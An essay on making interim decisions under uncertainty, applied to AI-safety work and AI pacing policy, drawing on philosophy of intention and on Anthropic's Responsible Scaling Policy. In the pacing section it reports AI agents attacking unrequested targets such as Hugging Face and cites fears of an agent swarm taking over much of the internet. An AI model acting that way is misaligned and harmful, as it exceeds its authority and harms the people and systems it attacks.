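People who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who hadn't. That comparison could mislead, because people who make changes may differ from people who don't. The coin allows a better one, since chance alone decided who got heads:

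effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For example, if heads made people 12 percentage points more likely to change and raised average happiness by 0.12 points, the estimated effect of changing would be one point. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only through what people did.

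Using this method, Levitt found that making a change had no significant effect on happiness after two months. After six months, important changes had raised happiness by about one standard deviation, while less important ones, such as going on a diet, had no significant effect. If people were good at judging when to change, those who could be swayed by a coin should have been about equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. In the abstract of the published version (2021), he adds that people whose coin toss came up for change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

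The study has serious selection problems, many of which Levitt discusses:

- He recruited mainly through media connected with *Freakonomics*, his popular economics brand, and his participants tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to consider letting a coin decide.
- He got 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six. People who had obeyed the coin may have been more likely to reply.
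- Participants reported their own behavior and happiness, and may not have been truthful. About 30% named a friend or relative who could confirm what they did.

Levitt thinks these problems probably exaggerate how often people followed the coin, but he sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness. He also considers whether his participants were bad at deciding and had put off obvious changes for too long. In that case, he would have expected the benefits to show within two months.

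Even if the result is right, it addresses only part of the researcher's problem. Participants' happiness after quitting a job doesn't show whether other people were harmed, and most of these changes put only the participants and those close to them at risk. The result is most relevant to someone who has spent a year unable to decide whether to leave an unrelated job for AI safety work. If she could return to her old career and is unlikely to do harm, the result gives her reason to suspect that she is being too cautious. It does not justify a funder tossing a coin over a campaign that might harm the whole field.

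### The evidence dilemma and the argument for maximin

Governments deciding whether to regulate AI face what the international scientific report on AI safety calls the evidence dilemma. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a similar dilemma, in which premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but moving slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk. More research would help, but Karnofsky thinks a mature understanding could easily take decades.

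Karnofsky suggests that companies also adopt rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. Mistakes do less harm when companies correct them sooner, so this approach lets people act with less confidence, but only if companies make the corrections. He says critics should therefore pay less attention to how rigorous the first version is, and more to how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the open questions.

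In his Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson responds to writers who say that governments shouldn't regulate on the basis of risks that nobody can quantify. He points out that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise figures. He also cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equivalent. He argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can use maximin and choose the policy with the best worst case. He thinks this favors regulating AI now over waiting.

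Tokson is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. But maximin favors regulation only if the worst case without it is worse than the worst case with it. *AI as Normal Technology*, the paper he was answering, disputes that this condition holds. It predicts that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. It argues that interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, and recommends that governments focus on reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient.

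That reply doesn't defeat Tokson's argument either. If the worst result of drastic regulation is deeper inequality and the worst result of doing nothing is extinction, maximin still favors regulation. It would favor doing nothing only if regulation could lead to something as bad as extinction, for example by driving dangerous work into secret projects.

Maximin also ignores how likely each worst case is, so it would justify any sacrifice that made the worst case even slightly better. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only to "nontrivial" risks, and he accepts that regulation may be unjustified if its likely harms outweigh its benefits. But then regulators need at least a rough idea of the probabilities, so the dispute is again about whether AI is likely to become uncontrollable.

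### Proposals to pace AI development

In 2026 the dispute moved from whether to regulate AI to how fast companies should develop it. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) accepts that the evidence is uncertain and recommends taking steps now that would do little damage if the risks prove overblown, so that the government could slow development later if it had to. This resembles the option to prepare in the payoff table because both give up a little now to keep a choice open.

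Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

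He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to show how a dangerous AI agent would behave, but they no longer are. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument from option value, because the delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn something and then act on it.

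By the end of November, Amodei had made the proposal more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the ideas include a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

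Many of the objections to a freeze concern who would gain from it. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), researcher David Bellamy says a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates that his own institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. Alvaro Bedoya, a former US competition regulator, warns that locked-out rivals may have to sell themselves or close. NPR also reports that four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down.

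Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that the evaluators Amodei favors have ties to his company. These conflicts of interest are good reasons not to rely on Amodei's word or let companies set the pace among themselves. But they don't show that the present pace is safe, and Karpf also thinks the unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

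Other critics fear that China would take the lead. President Trump wrote that only China is happy about the warnings that AI could endanger humanity. Amodei agrees that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions may make the agreement he wants harder to reach. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has instead proposed negotiating a freeze with China that would last until both governments can ensure that AI won't escape human control.

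Other critics think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, and that companies haven't given the evaluators the full access they promised.

The threshold gives a rough way to compare short and long delays. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of ten years of AI's benefits, and an unnecessary delay loses only the benefits AI would have provided during that time. A six-week delay is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a two-year delay if it has more than about a 17% chance. These are the chances that the delay itself would prevent the catastrophe, so someone could think catastrophe quite likely and still doubt that six weeks would help.

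A delay can also cause losses that outlast it. If small companies closed during a two-year freeze, they wouldn't reopen when it ended, and if China gained a lead, the United States might never regain it. Adding losses worth another ten years of benefits would raise the threshold for a two-year delay from 17% to about 55%. Rice's freeze would reduce the risk of the United States losing its lead, because China would stop too, but it wouldn't keep small companies from closing.

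## Committing to an interim choice and revisiting it

When the researcher reaches the deadline she set, evaluations still look slightly better than a campaign. She starts on evaluations and writes down when she will revisit the question. This planned review makes her choice an interim decision. Someone who makes a final decision may also change her mind, but she has no plan to reconsider.

An interim decision also differs from a guess. The researcher could guess that campaigns don't work without acting on that guess, or choose evaluations without forming a view on which is better. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the philosopher Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* explains that people often choose without judging their option the best, usually because they lack the time or resources to find out.

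An experiment is worth doing for what it teaches. Evaluations yield 10 units a month even if the researcher learns nothing from them, so she doesn't need to justify them as an experiment. If she does call them an experiment, she should be able to name a result that would make her stop doing them.

### Acting before the thinking is finished

The philosopher Julia Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* distinguishes transitional opinions, which people hold while still working through their evidence, from terminal opinions, which they reach at the end. In her example, Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence in a murder case and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. When she studies the evidence more closely, she realizes that somebody framed him, and her confidence falls to 2%.

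Fletcher's 90% was a reasonable opinion at that stage, even though the evidence as a whole never supported it. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel says that a transitional opinion is rational if the person uses an acceptable method and her opinion rests on the evidence she has considered so far and reflects how carefully she has considered it. If Fletcher had started at 2% by believing the opposite of whatever the evidence seemed to show, she would have been irrational and right only by luck.

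Staffel thinks people are usually reluctant to act on transitional opinions, but she allows for exceptions:

- *Acting has little downside either way.* Fletcher can stop Fred from destroying evidence, which is a sensible precaution whether or not he is guilty.
- *Time runs out.* A logic student is 80% confident of an answer and has started to check it when the test ends, so she writes it down.
- *The problem is too hard to finish.*

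She also cites Good's theorem as a reason to prefer acting on terminal opinions, since they take account of all the evidence. For the researcher, though, further thought takes time.

A terminal opinion needn't be confident. If the researcher has worked through everything she has and thinks there is a 30% chance that a campaign would pay off, she has finished deliberating, even though new evidence could change her mind. She can act on that figure without special justification. If she stopped with half her interview notes unread, her opinion is still transitional, and she might begin with work useful under either option, such as studying how companies respond to bad test results, which a campaigner would also need to know.

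### Plans that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what a person judges she should do, given her current beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, she has no general reason to stick to the intention. Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, thinks this comparison can mislead. People make plans because deliberation takes time, and because they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. A plan they constantly reconsidered would be little use for either purpose, so they should normally not reconsider it.

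You have to reconsider a plan if you learn that you can't carry it out, but not if you learn of another reason in its favor. Bratman is most interested in the cases in between. Suppose you have decided to go to the theater, and you find that the tickets cost more than you expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. To judge whether you should reconsider, Bratman asks whether you would change your plan if you did, and whether the improvement would be worth the time and effort of reconsidering.

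If the researcher needs a month to reconsider, she gives up 10 units. A new option that yields 0.3 units a month more than evaluations would gain her only 8.7 units over the following 29 months. She therefore does better not to reconsider, even though she would switch if she did.

A person can't be sure whether reconsidering a choice is worthwhile without doing some of the reconsidering, which brings back the regress of deciding how to decide. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves them well enough in the long run, even if it sometimes leads them to miss a worthwhile change. But few people choose an AI-risk intervention often enough to develop good habits for it. Writing down in advance what would trigger a review can partly substitute for such habits.

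In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defines a resolution as an intention meant partly to withstand the temptations a person expects to face in carrying it out. For Holton, people show weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Keeping a resolution can also be unreasonable. Someone who decides to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and is desperate after one, would merely be stubborn to continue.

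Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, separates reconsidering a resolution from revising it. A resolution gives a person a reason not to reopen the question when temptation prompts her to. Once she has reopened it, the fact that she made the resolution is only one consideration among many. Holton uses an example to show why refusing to reconsider can be rational. You are defending a ship and know only roughly where an attack is coming from. You could calculate the attacker's position and use a single missile, but you expect other attacks, so you plan to fire a barrage over the whole area. It is still sensible not to stop and calculate later, even though you would change the plan if you did.

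A dull month of testing or a colleague's enthusiasm for campaigns is no reason for the researcher to reopen her choice, but news that ministers want to discuss an agreement might be. When she reviews it, she shouldn't favor evaluations just because she chose them last time.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that an intention not to reconsider is as vulnerable to temptation as the resolution it protects. This gives the researcher a reason to involve someone else in deciding when to reopen the question.

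### A simulation of bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often a program should reconsider its plans. The program moved around a grid with obstacles, where holes worth different numbers of points appeared at random and later vanished. It scored a hole's points if it got there in time, but the grid kept changing while it planned its route. Kinny and Georgeff measured the share of available points it scored.

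A bold program finished each route before planning again, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. The bold program did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time checking plans that were still good. The cautious program tended to do better when the grid changed quickly, because it detected when its target had vanished or a better one had appeared. Its performance got worse as planning took longer.

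Kinny and Georgeff also tried programs that stuck to a plan until a particular event occurred, such as the target hole disappearing. Reacting to that event helped, because a program that ignored it would keep walking toward a hole that was no longer there. A review trigger likewise keeps an interim choice in place until a specified event occurs.

The researcher should base how often she reviews her choice on how often the ranking of her options changes. AI changes quickly, but a new model may come out every month without affecting whether evaluations are a better option than a campaign.

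A rough formula shows how often to review. Suppose a review takes a week and therefore costs 2.5 units, and the researcher loses 10 units for every month she continues after another option has become better. Let *h* be the monthly chance of such a change. If she reviews every *T* months, she notices a change *T*/2 months late on average. Her expected loss per month is then about:

2.5/*T* + 10*h* × *T*/2

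This is lowest when *T* = √(0.5/*h*).

| Monthly chance that the ranking changes | Best time between reviews |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 10 months |
| 2% | 5 months |
| 8% | 2.5 months |

Nobody knows *h* for AI-risk interventions, but a rough guess is enough. If the researcher's estimate is four times the true value, she reviews twice as often as she should, and her loss is only 25% above the minimum.

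### When an interim choice pays

How much the researcher gains from an interim choice depends on where the new information comes from. All but the first of these plans use the same information, an answer that is 80% accurate and would take her six months of full-time work to find.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work on evaluations and never revisit the choice | 36 × 10 | 360 |
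| Inquire full time for six months, then choose | 30 × 13.4 | 402 |
| Work on evaluations, and get the answer unaided after six months | 6 × 10 + 30 × 13.4 | 462 |
| Inquire with 20% of her time for 30 months, and spend the rest on evaluations | 30 × 8 + 6 × 13.4 | 320 |

The last plan looks like a sensible compromise, but it has the worst result. It takes as much work as the full-time inquiry, and the answer arrives when she has only six months left to use it. If she gave the inquiry half her time, she would finish in a year and could expect 382 units. Below about a third of her time, she would do better never to inquire. (A part-time inquiry does better if it produces useful partial answers along the way.)

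An interim choice is most useful when the researcher can gather information without taking time from her work. She might learn from a vote in parliament, somebody else's study, or what companies do with her test results. If she has to find the answer herself, she should usually do it early, in a single block of time.

Switching also takes time. Suppose moving from evaluations to a campaign takes three months, during which she produces nothing. There is a 38% chance that the answer will lead her to switch, so the 462 units fall to about 440. If the move took more than about 14 months, she should stay with evaluations whatever the answer.

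The time lost to switching matters more as the deadline approaches. With *m* months left and three needed to switch, the campaign is better only if its chance of success is above *m* / (3(*m* − 3)).

| Months left | Chance of paying off that justifies a switch |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 37% |
| 12 | 44% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 4.5 or fewer | None |

An encouraging answer from the 80% accurate inquiry raises the chance to 63%, which justifies switching with a year left but not with six months left. An encouraging answer from a 60% accurate inquiry raises it to 39%, which is enough with 30 months left but not with 12. She should therefore require stronger evidence at later reviews, and can stop holding reviews once no finding could justify a switch.

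### Triggers, dates and judges

Water managers have to build defenses without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for planning under this uncertainty and applies it to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting their goals, then map the measures that could follow it. They begin with measures that help now and keep good later options open, and they choose indicators to watch and the levels at which to take the next step.

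The trigger has to leave enough time to replace the measure before it fails. Suppose a dike will be adequate until the sea has risen by 50 centimeters. If the sea rises one centimeter a year and a replacement takes 15 years to build, work should begin at 35 centimeters. The planners don't have to predict when the sea will reach that level, because they can measure it.

The researcher can't measure the risk from AI in this way, but she can watch for events that affect whether evaluations reduce it. Her plan might look like this:

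| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A company withdraws her access to its models | Move to another company she has already approached |
| Two companies in a row ignore serious test results | Compare evaluations and the campaign again within two weeks |
| Governments announce talks on an AI agreement | Compare them again within two weeks |
| Five months pass without any of these | Hold a one-week review |
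| Somebody publishes a new argument for campaigning | Save it for the next review |

Some triggers, like the first one, can settle what to do without further deliberation. Makowski argues in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016) that plans need plasticity as well as the stability Bratman describes, mainly for cases where people abandon a plan without reconsidering it.

The fixed date covers changes that nobody anticipated. She could cover more possibilities by adding triggers, but each one could also set off a false alarm. With five triggers, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm every three months, she has a 41% chance of at least one needless review in that time.

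She should also write down what she expects to happen. If she has written that at least two companies will change a release within a year because of her results, and none does, she will find it harder to tell herself that she never expected much.

The researcher may not be the best judge of the result. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2011) found that when people deliberate after making a decision, they tend to focus on the advantages of their goal to defend it, and end up more committed. A review she does alone may therefore strengthen her attachment to evaluations regardless of the evidence. She could ask someone who works on neither option to read her original reasons and predictions and recommend what to do. If she rejects the recommendation, she should have to explain why in writing.

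### Radical optionality

Governments can also make interim choices. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it well later. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some governance, though nobody yet knows the best kind. They also assume that competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to resolve may have too little time to prepare.

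Their recommendations include:

- requiring AI companies to report on their most advanced systems
- protecting employees who disclose dangers to the government
- sharing information about AI capabilities with allies
- writing legal definitions that regulators can update faster than a statute
- building the capacity to test models before release
- setting voluntary standards for protecting models against theft

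Winter and Bullock expect people who disagree about how dangerous AI is to agree on building this capacity. They say it would place only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That seems optimistic for the testing proposal, which includes mandatory tests. They also say that, given the stakes, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. That reasoning would justify almost any program, so it doesn't help a government with few AI experts decide where to put them.

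A government with the capacity to regulate still has to decide when to use it. Winter and Bullock say it should regulate if it becomes clear that regulation is needed, but optimists and pessimists will probably disagree about when that has happened. A government could reduce this problem by agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, it could commit to making security standards mandatory if someone steals a frontier model, or to holding a legislative vote within 60 days of a model passing a certain test.

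### Switching too often or never

If a researcher changed direction every six months and each change took three months, she would spend half her time changing direction, even if she followed the best available argument each time. The time a switch takes gives her a reason to keep her current choice when the options are close. A rule against reopening the choice between reviews keeps her from spending her time comparing options.

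People can also stay too long because of what they have already put in. A year spent on evaluations is gone whatever the researcher does next, so not wanting to waste it is no reason to stay. But the year may have made her better at the work. If she now produces 12 units a month instead of 10, a campaign needs a 40% chance of succeeding to match that, even if switching takes no time. To separate the time already spent from the skill she gained, she can ask what a newcomer with her present skills and contacts would choose.

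Holton points out that thinking about sunk costs can motivate people to keep their resolutions, whether or not it is rational. This might help the researcher through a dull month between reviews, but it would do harm if she let it influence the review itself.

After three years, someone who chose to work on evaluations may think of herself as an evaluator, and most of her friends may be evaluators too. Ullmann-Margalit argues that big decisions change the person who makes them, so the choice will have partly shaped the person who later reviews it. A whole field can change in a similar way, because people who lose faith in evaluations tend to leave. A survey of those who remain will therefore make evaluations look better than a survey of everyone who has tried them.

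Funding can unintentionally make a choice permanent. If the researcher has a 36-month grant that she may spend only on evaluations, she can't use what she learns after six months. She can expect 360 units, compared with 440 if she could switch and keep the money. A funder could let her move the rest of the grant to another intervention after a review, and pay her during the transition. Long grants are still useful because people are reluctant to move to a new city or hire staff for a project that might end in six months.

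### Open Philanthropy's change of mind about AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He explained why he didn't recommend donating to the institute, which worked on AI risk and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He objected, among other things, that it had neglected the difference between an agent, which pursues goals in the world, and a tool, which works out an answer and leaves the user to act on it. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, and he thought advanced AI might work the same way. He said his views were open to revision and described how people might change them.

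Four years later, Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, when it made AI risk one of its main priorities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons not to worry, probably including the difference between tools and agents. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers and saw how they reacted to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

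Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite reservations about its research. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and remains one of the largest funders of work on AI risk.

Karnofsky's 2012 position was easier to revise because part of it depended on whether experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, which he could check by meeting them. He also learned much of what he needed while building a funder that worked on other causes, so learning it took little time away from that work. He hadn't set a review date, and four years is a long time in a field that was then tiny. But *Superintelligence* didn't come out until 2014, so an earlier review might have reached the same conclusion as the 2012 post.

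The OpenAI grant was harder to revisit. Open Philanthropy couldn't take back the money it had paid, and OpenAI later became one of the companies racing to build more capable systems. The grant announcement also disclosed personal ties between Karnofsky and people at OpenAI, which would have made it hard for him to judge the grant impartially later.

A change in the other direction would be harder today. In 2012 Karnofsky could change his mind about AI risk without closing a program. If Coefficient Giving now concluded that AI risk mattered less than it had thought, many organizations would lose a major source of income. Some of the staff reviewing the question would also know that their own jobs depended on the answer. Coefficient Giving has shown that it can enter a field when the evidence changes, but we can infer little from that about whether it could leave this one.

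### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, if the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached that point.

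Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks from the company's models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping the company's model training while its competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. If only the careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could easily meet the strictest requirements alone.

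Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* he was worried that without the fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. A more basic complaint is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back, so a company that will pause only when it is comfortably ahead has promised much less.

Holton's account of weakness of will helps clarify what the two sides disagree about. A promise to pause has to withstand competitive pressure, so giving way to that pressure looks like weakness. But for Holton, a person isn't weak-willed if she revises a resolution because she has come to believe that its premise was false, unless that belief is a rationalization prompted by the temptation. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would follow its example with equally strong rules. If it dropped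 the promise because they hadn't, it had a reason to revise, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the real reason or a rationalization.

Anthropic could have made this easier to judge by stating in its first policy that it would reconsider its promise if no law or similar promise bound its main competitors by a certain date. The objection that a cautious company's pause might help a reckless one was already familiar in 2022, when Larsen and colleagues discussed it. Anthropic did part of this in a footnote to the 2024 version, which stated that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. But in 2026 the company replaced the general commitment instead of invoking that exception.

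Anthropic's later conduct fits its stated reason fairly well. Amodei's proposals for pacing would slow other companies too. Anthropic also says it has delayed its next model, but that delay was voluntary.

Karnofsky's advice to judge companies by how often they improve their policies needs qualifying, because a revision can also remove a policy's most important part. An outside body could have judged whether the conditions for dropping the promise had been met, much as a colleague might judge the researcher's review.

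Some employees may also have joined Anthropic because of its promise, and some officials may have seen it as a reason not to regulate. Holton observes that we teach children not to reopen a question once they have knowingly led somebody to rely on them. A company that wants to be free to revise a promise should say so when making it, so that others know how much they can rely on it.
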